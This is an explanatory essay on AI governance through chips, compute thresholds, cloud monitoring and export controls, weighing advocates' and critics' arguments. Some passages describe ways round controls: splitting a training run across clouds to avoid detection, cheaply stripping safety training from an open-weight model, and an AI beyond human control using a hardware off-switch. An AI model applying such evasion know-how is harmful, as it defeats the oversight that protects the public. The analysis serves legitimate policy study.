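# Does restricting access to chips, data and model weights make AI safer?

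## The inputs to AI and how access to them is restricted

Governments and companies limit who can obtain the inputs to advanced AI systems and who can copy the finished systems. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. The European Union puts extra duties on developers who use very large amounts of computing power. Many developers keep their systems on their own servers and let customers use them only over the internet. Trade and military advantage explain much of this, but people also defend the restrictions as safety measures, arguing that they slow the arrival of dangerous systems and give governments rules they can enforce. Others argue that the restrictions protect little or create new dangers.

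### What goes in and what comes out

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list three technical inputs to AI: computing power, data and algorithms, to which they add the skilled people who bring these together. Computing power, or "compute", comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Data is the material from which a system learns, such as text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the methods, written as code, that determine a system's structure and how it learns. Skilled people matter partly because they find better algorithms. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as others before them. Such advances improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.

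An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in a certain structure. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, roughly speaking, a computer uses the current weights to predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Anyone who has a copy of the resulting weights can run the model and alter it.

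Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a figure used in European law, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, if every chip ran at full speed the whole time, which never happens in practice. From 2010 to 2024, the compute used in leading training runs grew about fourfold a year.

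After the main training run, developers improve a model further, for instance by training it on examples of good answers ("fine-tuning"). As of 2024, this usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can add as much capability as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but popular models serve millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024. A shortage of chips therefore limits both what a developer can train and how many copies of a model anyone can run at once. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary now.

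Data, algorithms and weights are information, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A chip is a physical object that only one customer can use at a time. This difference is the main reason advocates of restriction concentrate on chips. Like chips, skilled people cannot be copied, but they can change employers and take what they know with them.

Chips cannot be copied freely, but a company can use chips it does not own by renting time on them in a data centre, often in another country. This is called remote access. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training a second model on the first one's outputs, which engineers call distillation.

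### Four kinds of restriction

The bluntest restriction is to deny someone the input. Export controls do this by forbidding people to send listed goods, software or services abroad, or by requiring a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the chips most useful for AI from Chinese organisations. But a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia, and controls on shipping alone do not determine who may rent it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, dealt with renting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country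 under a US arms embargo.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the cut-off for what counts as significant at 12 million points of "total processing performance", the US government's score for the power of chips. An earlier rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, places Nvidia's H200 chip below 21,000 points, so a data centre could rent more than 570 H200s to such customers before reaching the cut-off. The November rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Chips going to American-owned companies there are exempt if whoever ships or transfers them reports to the bureau.

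A government can instead leave the input available and attach duties to its use. The usual tool is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer faces extra legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above that amount has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. No one in Europe has to ask permission to train such a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must:

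- notify the Commission within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the threshold or it is clear that it will;
- evaluate the model, including by deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Developers who publish their weights have these duties too. A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it. The Commission may also designate a model that was trained with less compute. It has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

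Opinions also differ on which compute to count. Recital 111, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and includes the compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning adds little to the total and many companies may repeatedly fine-tune the same model. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a higher reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

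Monitoring restricts developers less, because they can still use the input but a regulator can see that use. Cloud companies, which rent out data centres, are well placed to do the monitoring, since most AI developers own too few chips to train a large model themselves. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, explain that a cloud company can observe how many chips a customer uses, of what type, when, and with how much internet traffic, all without reading the customer's data. Traffic tends to differ between training and inference, because chips that serve the public need a constant connection to users, while chips in a training run mostly read data stored on site.

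The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were and to report those who rented compute to train large AI models. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, each report would cover the expected amount of compute, the start and completion dates, and information about the model. The proposal seems to have stalled. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the policy database AGORA, lists it as not enacted.

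A narrower form of monitoring did become law in January 2026, when the United States began to consider, case by case, licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register, an applicant must list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them. The applicant must also certify that the buyer will screen its own customers. These are conditions of the licence, so they cover only chips that go through the licensing process.

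The last kind of restriction usually comes from developers themselves, who can withhold what they have made or what they know. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let customers send requests to the model over the internet but kept the weights. By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. To reinforce developers' restrictions, the US Bureau of Industry and Security placed an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in January 2025. It never enforced the wider rule that contained the control, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for weights.

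Developers can also withhold information from the model itself by filtering its training data, which means removing chosen material, such as text on dangerous pathogens, before training begins. Keeping a closed model on a server restricts access to what it has learned, whereas filtering, if it works, prevents the model from learning the material at all. A thief who copied the filtered model's weights would therefore not get that knowledge.

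### What "safer" can mean

People who argue about these measures often have different dangers in mind. One is misuse, such as someone using AI to build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or flood a country with propaganda. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it. A third is conflict between states, which AI could make more likely through new weapons or the fear that a rival will get them first. A fourth is concentration of power. A few companies or governments might gain so much AI capability that courts, voters and competitors could no longer restrain them.

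A measure can serve one of these aims and damage another. A chip control might reduce misuse by keeping a hostile government from training a model that finds weaknesses in power grids, but it would also give that government a grievance and a reason to retaliate. Sastry and colleagues record that China responded to the American controls by imposing export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. They list worse tensions between states among the drawbacks of export controls, along with a concentration of power in the countries and organisations that keep their access to compute. Whether such a control makes the world safer depends on how much weight one gives to sabotage and how much to hostility between two nuclear powers, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

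To justify its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites foreign adversaries' weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. These are mostly risks of misuse. The list omits loss of control, the danger that worries many safety researchers most, and an American company can lose control of a model just as a Chinese one can. Anyone who defends chip controls as protection against loss of control therefore needs other arguments, for example that the controls leave fewer developers in the race or give the leading ones room to slow down.

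### Four questions for any restriction

Four questions help to judge a restriction, whatever its kind.

1. Does the danger depend on this input?
2. Can anyone actually withhold the input?
3. Does anyone use the time gained?
4. What harm does the restriction itself cause?

Limiting chips does little to stop a developer who can build a dangerous model with few of them. Heim and colleagues, who favour compute governance, accept this and recommend it for risks from a small number of compute-intensive models. It is also unclear whether access can be withheld in practice. Buyers who are denied chips smuggle them, rent them or find another manufacturer, and once weights are published, no one can control their spread.

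Most restrictions delay the development of AI capabilities rather than prevent it. As algorithms become more efficient, a developer with fewer chips can later reach the capability that a better-supplied rival has today. The delay helps if people use it to do safety research, build defences against misuse or negotiate common rules. Some would go further and use control over compute for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Monitoring and reporting duties provide information more than delay, so their value depends on whether regulators act on the warnings they receive.

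A restriction does little for safety if the danger comes from something other than the restricted input, if the input leaks, or if nobody makes use of the delay. It still has drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues list several, including invasions of privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the loss of useful applications in affected countries.

Advocates of compute governance, such as Sastry, Heim and their co-authors, hold that chips give governments their best means of controlling frontier AI, provided that the rules stay narrow. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubt that training compute is a good measure of danger, and expect thresholds based on it to go out of date quickly. Critics of licensing, among them Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, warn that requiring permits for large-scale computing would shut out competitors and concentrate power. Some scholars of US–China relations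 think that chip controls hasten China's independence from foreign suppliers and so erode the leverage that the controls depend on. Supporters of pacing AI development value restrictions mainly for the slowdown they might make possible, but disagree about whether controls aimed at one country make a joint slowdown more or less likely.

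## The case that restricting chips makes AI safer

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for controlling AI through chips. They argue that a government can find, count and withhold chips and trace them back to a few suppliers, but can do little of this with algorithms or trained models. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI when it appeared, and the nineteen differ widely over which of its policy ideas would be desirable. Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors wrote a short version, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which says it is healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

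### Why chips are easier to control than code

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment, usually in one place, which makes it detectable. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, enough for about 20,000 American homes. Large data centres can cover several football fields, and their builders need permits and a big connection to the power grid. Satellites can photograph these sites and infrared cameras can detect their heat, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But a photograph does not show what the chips inside are doing. Most large data centres house general-purpose computers, and inspectors cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation by power readings alone. Ansari found no published figures on how often inspectors relying on power readings would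 confuse the two.

Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever has them can stop others from using them, if necessary by pulling out a cable. A hacker who breaks into a data centre can steal computing time only until the operator notices. Information is much harder to take back. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, then work out whether a cluster could train a model of a given size. No one can measure people's skills like that, and citation counts are a poor guide to what a scientist could build.

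The last of the four properties is a concentrated supply chain. Manufacturers make advanced chips by printing billions of microscopic switches onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC of Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's best AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. Nvidia, which designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to others, held more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These processors also need very fast memory in the same package to keep them supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply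 most of this memory.

A government controlling AI chips therefore deals with few companies and can leave ordinary electronics alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Chips will always be physical objects, but the industry may not stay so concentrated. China is spending heavily to build its own chips, and Ansari reports that experts disagree about how far behind it is.

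### Seeing, steering and enforcing

According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties let governments see who is building what, influence who can build, and enforce rules.

Governments could keep a registry of advanced AI chips to see who is building what. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so each chip had a known owner from the factory until it was scrapped. Auditors could check the registry against the chips in data centres and hold the last listed owner responsible for any that were missing. Each chip would need an unforgeable identity. Tiny random differences between chips could serve as fingerprints, though engineers do not yet know how secure and practical this would be. Secret factories are a smaller worry, since hardly anyone could build one that makes chips close to the best.

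A registry records where a chip should be, but a server at a known location can check where it is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

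The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some method of tracking chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm this. In November 2026 the Senate was considering adding the Act and two other chip-security measures to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate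 Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December. Congress has not yet passed the Act.

Steering means deciding who gets compute. Export controls deny it to some users, but a government can also give it to others. If officials expect the next generation of models to be good at breaking into computer systems, they could buy data-centre time for researchers who build automatic defences, so that the defences arrive before the attacks. They could also require those researchers to publish their tools. The United States and Britain already have public programmes that give academics compute, though their main purpose is to narrow the gap with industry. Money for chips achieves little, however, if the recipients lack skilled staff.

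Sastry and colleagues also describe a more drastic form of steering, a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the best new chips at market prices and decide how fast to release them. In one illustration, officials meet every six months to assess whether society is keeping up with AI. If it is not, they fill only half of each order and hold back the rest. They could rent out the held chips for harmless work to recover some of the cost, but the chips would lose value as better ones appeared. Sastry and colleagues admit that societies rarely trust officials with power over the pace of a whole field.

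Regulators could enforce safety rules by requiring a licence for large training runs. A developer who wants to use more than a set amount of compute would apply to a regulator and submit the results of safety audits. Cloud companies can refuse large amounts of compute to customers without a licence and cut off those who break its terms. A developer might respond by splitting the work between several cloud companies, which would have to pool information to notice. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, a research organisation, that the training of BLOOM, an open-weight language model, could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. A developer with its own chips doesn't need a cloud company, so some researchers want to build the limit into the hardware.

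In one design, a chip would exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of neighbouring chips but only slowly with all others, so that nobody could efficiently link thousands of them for a frontier training run. In another, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal speed unless a regulator kept renewing its cryptographic licence. Under the most ambitious proposal, a large run could start only after several parties, perhaps several governments, had each approved it with a digital signature. Nuclear weapons have similar locks that no single person can open.

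### What works in 2026 and what remains a design

Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. The main ones for this argument are:

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Ready or already in use | Cloud companies' usage records; physical inspection; export controls; reporting duties above a compute threshold |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
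| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips; proof that a developer trained a model as declared; off-switches; licences that the chip itself enforces |
| Speculative | Chips with built-in networking limits; training runs that need several parties' approval |

The measures that are ready are mostly administrative. They suit a government regulating companies on its own territory, and even there they cover reporting duties, not permits. Rival states that wanted to check each other's training runs would need on-chip counters and proofs of training, and neither exists in a production-grade version. The readiness ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along.

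Existing chips have some features to build on. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the owner's software can access them. The H100 also has a protected area that can verify which program is running on it. In the research Ansari reviewed, this worked on only one chip at a time, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop proper on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work began in 2026, the controls would be in place between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari estimates that the United States and its allies could lose their dominance in chip manufacturing, and with it the ability to impose such designs on everyone, between 2032 and 2036, so at the early end of that range the controls would come too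 late.

Owners could also tamper with the chips. Ansari expects companies that want to evade the rules to attack the software. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter the circuits, but only one chip at a time, which would be too expensive to do for thousands of them. Controls could therefore work without being tamper-proof, provided that cheating cost most owners more than complying and that a state that cheated left traces inspectors could find. Sabotage at the factory would be worse, because one hidden flaw could affect a whole production run. Sastry and colleagues add that an off-switch is itself a weak point, since a hacker or an AI system beyond human control might use it to disable computing that people depend on.

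### From fewer chips to more safety

Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only how people use AI would miss the worst risks. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it on relatively few chips, so regulators could not find every user, and a thief who had stolen the weights would ignore the rules. A model might also do damage inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it. They therefore want regulators to act at the training stage as well, when a developer needs thousands of chips. The argument that this would make AI safer has four steps, and each rests on a premise that could be false.

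One argument for restricting chips is that if fewer organisations can train frontier models, fewer can cut corners on safety or have their weights stolen. This assumes that dangerous capabilities require a lot of compute, and that developers who are denied chips cannot smuggle or rent them. Compute has certainly mattered so far. Models' scores on their training tasks have improved predictably as developers used more of it, and the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

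With fewer rivals close behind, cautious developers have a longer lead and can use some of it for testing. They may need that time, because safe systems could prove much more expensive to build than unsafe ones. This argument assumes that the developers who keep their chips are the cautious ones and will use their lead for testing. That assumption is the weakest part of the case for export controls, which sort developers by country and not by how careful they are. Sastry and colleagues themselves call this kind of steering a blunt tool, because it depends on knowing in advance which projects are likely to do harm.

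Delay also gives everyone else time to prepare. While only a few developers have a dangerous capability, those developers could build defences, such as software that finds and repairs security holes before criminals have models that can exploit them. Better algorithms eventually let others develop the capability but, as Heim and colleagues point out, they also help the leaders. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, whoever has the most compute will probably still have the best models.

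That protects people only if defenders with a stronger model can counter what attackers do with a weaker one. This is plausible for software, where a repair can reach millions of machines within days, but less so for biological weapons, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to help make one, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether the spread of AI will favour attack or defence.

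Finally, control over chips makes other rules credible. A fine is a weak deterrent because no company could pay for the damage of a catastrophe. A regulator that can withhold compute can stop a reckless training run before it finishes. Governments could also refuse chips to countries that do not regulate AI. These powers work only if regulators learn of violations in time and are willing to act, even against their own country's most valuable companies.

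A government could take this last step while still selling chips to the whole world, rivals included, by making its own developers pass safety tests before they receive more compute. For people who worry mainly about losing control of AI, this is the strongest part of the case, because it applies to the developers at the frontier as well as those trying to catch up.

### How far the comparison with uranium holds

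Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, partly to show that the world has controlled a sought-after technology before. A state that wants material for a bomb must mine uranium ore, process it and enrich it, which means raising the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Building a frontier model similarly requires manufacturing chips, gathering them in a data centre and training the model. Both processes are slow and expensive, outsiders can monitor them, and they can serve peaceful ends. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, because chips process data as centrifuges process uranium.

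Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep accounts of nuclear material, visit sites and install cameras. Sastry and colleagues partly credit such measures for the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each type of nuclear-related equipment on the international control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

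The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker when it comes to smuggling. A radiation detector at a port can find smuggled nuclear material, but a box of AI chips looks much like any other electronics. A bomb also needs a roughly fixed amount of enriched uranium, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve.

Uranium is a fair comparison for the problem of stopping someone from building a frontier model, but the comparison breaks down completely once the model is trained and the problem is stopping its spread. A state that obtains the design of a nuclear weapon still has to produce the material, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive step of training altogether. Sastry and colleagues accept this and conclude that controls on chips need to be paired with strong security for weights.

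The political record is also a reason to keep hopes modest. States built the nuclear control regime piecemeal over decades, usually in response to crises, and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and, as Ansari points out, it cannot switch off a reactor remotely. A country that imports chips may be unwilling to let a foreign government switch off its data centres.

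### Limits that the advocates concede

Some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what large language models such as GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch much harmless research. Controls on large training runs also don't stop people from modifying a model that is already public. Researchers used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, which then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

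Developers may also learn to train large models without a large data centre. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can work for models as large as those at the frontier. If it can, frontier training will become much harder to detect.

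To limit the drawbacks of compute controls, such as invasions of privacy, Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips out of the rules;
- collect as little information as possible and protect it well;
- control compute in advance only where the harm would be too great to compensate afterwards;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year;
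- write limits on regulators' powers into law, with appeals to the courts, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

The exemption for small-scale computing does the most to protect ordinary users. When the paper appeared in 2024, renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford. But the exemption leaves more computing power unregulated every year, as exempt chips become able to do what once took a supercomputer. Sastry and colleagues would not extend the rules to those chips, because that would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. Instead, they suggest that governments use the more powerful, regulated chips to build defences against harmful uses of the exempt ones.

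## The case that computing power is a poor measure of danger

Advocates of compute governance accept that some dangerous models need few chips, and they leave those models to other rules. Some critics think this concedes most of the argument. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) write that American policy assumes an AI system is dangerous mainly in proportion to the computing power used to build it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. They call this assumption a mirage. They accept that compute matters, but argue that officials never settled what harm they were trying to prevent, and so ended up regulating what they could count.

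### Weapons that need few chips

The main examples in *The LLM Mirage* come from war. The Ukrainian military makes large-scale use of AI models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. The other example is Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training a model to recognise the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

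Gupta and Reddie expect systems like these to matter more in a war than a far larger chatbot. If a weapon costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one costing millions, the side with the expensive weapons may be unable to afford a long war. They think the United States is especially vulnerable because its forces depend on aircraft carriers and other costly equipment. An enemy could exploit this weakness without matching American spending on data centres.

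The Ukrainian case is the better evidence, since those models are in use. A dataset suggests that someone wanted a ship-recognition model, but it does not prove that anyone has a working weapon. Neither case has much to do with engineered pathogens or loss of control, where the worry is about systems with broad abilities. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, including models of this size, from their rules. The examples do count against export controls. The United States introduced its 2022 chip controls partly to slow China's military modernisation, but a limit on the most powerful chips barely affects a weapon that runs on a Jetson.

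### When the count becomes the goal

Officials chose compute for practical reasons. Export-control agencies write rules as numerical limits and enforce them by licensing shipments, which works for chips but not for intentions or battlefield uses. The American executive order of October 2023 cited concerns about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but its reporting requirement applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

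According to Gupta and Reddie, policy then came to focus on the number instead of its purpose. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which contained the short-lived export control on weights and set compute quotas for many countries. Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration authorised sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Gupta and Reddie think officials could do this easily because no rule had defined the misuse it was supposed to prevent, so nobody had to produce evidence that the change was safe.

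A change of administration in the same period may explain the reversal just as well. A government that wanted to sell chips could also have loosened a rule about dangerous uses, but it would have had to argue about those uses in public, which would have been an improvement.

To fill the gap, Gupta and Reddie propose calling an AI system "weaponized" if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either much easier. It also counts if it could immediately do these things, whatever its developer intended. A model that monitors crops would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining before it could find military targets. They borrow the approach from the law of armed conflict, under which states must review a new weapon for its effects and expected use as well as what it is made of.

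Government evaluators would then test for such capabilities directly. In a chemical-weapons test, a model would have to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, since merely describing a nerve agent proves little. In a cybersecurity test, it would attack deliberately flawed programs while evaluators recorded how often it succeeded and how long it took. They would repeat some tests on ordinary hardware to see whether those capabilities appear without frontier compute. If a cluster of mid-range chips were enough, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

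The definition is broader than the battlefield examples suggest. A general-purpose model that can find unknown flaws in software would count as weaponized, so the definition would cover many frontier models as well as the small military ones. The terms "psychological harm" and "asymmetric advantage" would also give officials a great deal of discretion. The proposal keeps compute thresholds, but regulators would adjust them after testing. The disagreement with advocates of compute governance is therefore partly about whether to test models before setting a threshold or to use a threshold to decide which models to test.

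### More capability from the same training

Sara Hooker objects more generally that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain to build rules on. More compute reliably makes a model better at predicting text, but it is much harder to forecast how well the model will do on a particular task. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, a larger model may give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller one would and still get the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong answer rose even more. Whether an ability then leads to harm depends on who has access to the model and how well others can defend themselves.

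Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by spending more compute on inference, for instance by letting it reason at length before it replies. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with extra pretraining, the engineers' name for the main training run. Each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute:

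effective pretraining compute ≈ 10^(p + 0.7 × i)

Here 10^p is the compute used for pretraining and 10^i is the factor by which inference compute has grown. If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, p is 24 and i is 4. The result is 10^26.8, so the model might perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute would still be only a tenth of the European threshold.

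Ord identifies a serious limitation, which is that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help. Most of the extra compute might be wasted on an older model. In early 2025 developers were already raising that limit. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains also vary by task, and are largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and for work that takes people a long time.

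A regulator could count inference compute toward the threshold, but then the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord points out that this would mean regulating dangerous uses, whereas the present rules regulate dangerous objects. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument about the wider legal order, which treats the scale of pretraining as a bottleneck that can be used to monitor developers and exclude some of them.

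But heavy inference also needs chips. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same data centre can handle only a hundredth as many. Someone with a modest supply of chips might match a frontier model on a few important problems without being able to provide that performance to millions of users. Ord's argument therefore weakens the case for training thresholds much more than the case for limiting the total number of chips.

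### How many models cross the line

A threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028, and compares these forecasts with estimates for April 2025 from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
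|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning begin with the total compute that developers will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from an analysis of chip supply and use, and 6.3-fold, the rate at which training compute grew each year from 2017 to 2023. They give the lower estimate three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes in line with past practice. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

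The forecast that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from 2 to 81 implies growth of about 2.7-fold a year. The past data cover only "notable" models, which biases the forecast downwards. But outsiders have to guess the training compute of most closed models, and may guess too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the same is true of other developers' models, a 10^26 FLOP threshold will cover fewer models than the forecast implies and miss some frontier models.

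The forecast also doesn't give the number of models that European regulators will have to supervise. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and the Act may not cover all image and video generators. Companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total.

Regulators could keep the number of models covered steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of that run. But a model that was as dangerous as before could then drop out of the rules because a rival had trained a bigger one.

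### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for risk". They defend a limited use of it, to pick out the models that regulators should examine more closely. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine which precautions a developer must take. A regulator could impose some precautions based on compute alone, but should lift them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think Hooker raises relevant problems but misdescribes the existing laws, which mostly use thresholds in this limited way.

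Compute is a practical basis for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. Developers can't easily evade the rules by using less compute, because with the same methods that usually produces a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Estimated risk, tested capability and "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, would all track danger more closely, but they are harder to measure.

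Better drafting can close some of the gaps. A regulator could combine compute with the number of users, to catch models that many people depend on. Heim and Koessler want regulators to revise the compute threshold over time. Whether to raise or lower it isn't obvious, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but finding that models just above the threshold are harmless would be a reason to raise it. Ord suggests a second, lower limit of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to benefit from long inference, but admits that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

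For the European rules, this is a good answer to most of the criticism. When a harmless model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, and can contest the classification. It is harder to correct the mistake of missing a dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model, but it first has to find out that the model exists, and developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold.

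This defence does not apply to export controls, because they have no second stage in which someone tests for danger. Whether a seller gets a licence depends on the chips, the destination and the customers. A Chinese company that is refused chips cannot obtain them by passing a safety evaluation. An error therefore does much more harm than it does in Europe, and the people harmed may include researchers with no dangerous project.

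Export controls have to rest on a different argument, that fewer chips mean less training, fewer experiments and less inference. This argument can hold even if compute is a poor measure of any one model's danger, but only if the controls work and the denied uses are, on the whole, more dangerous than the permitted ones.

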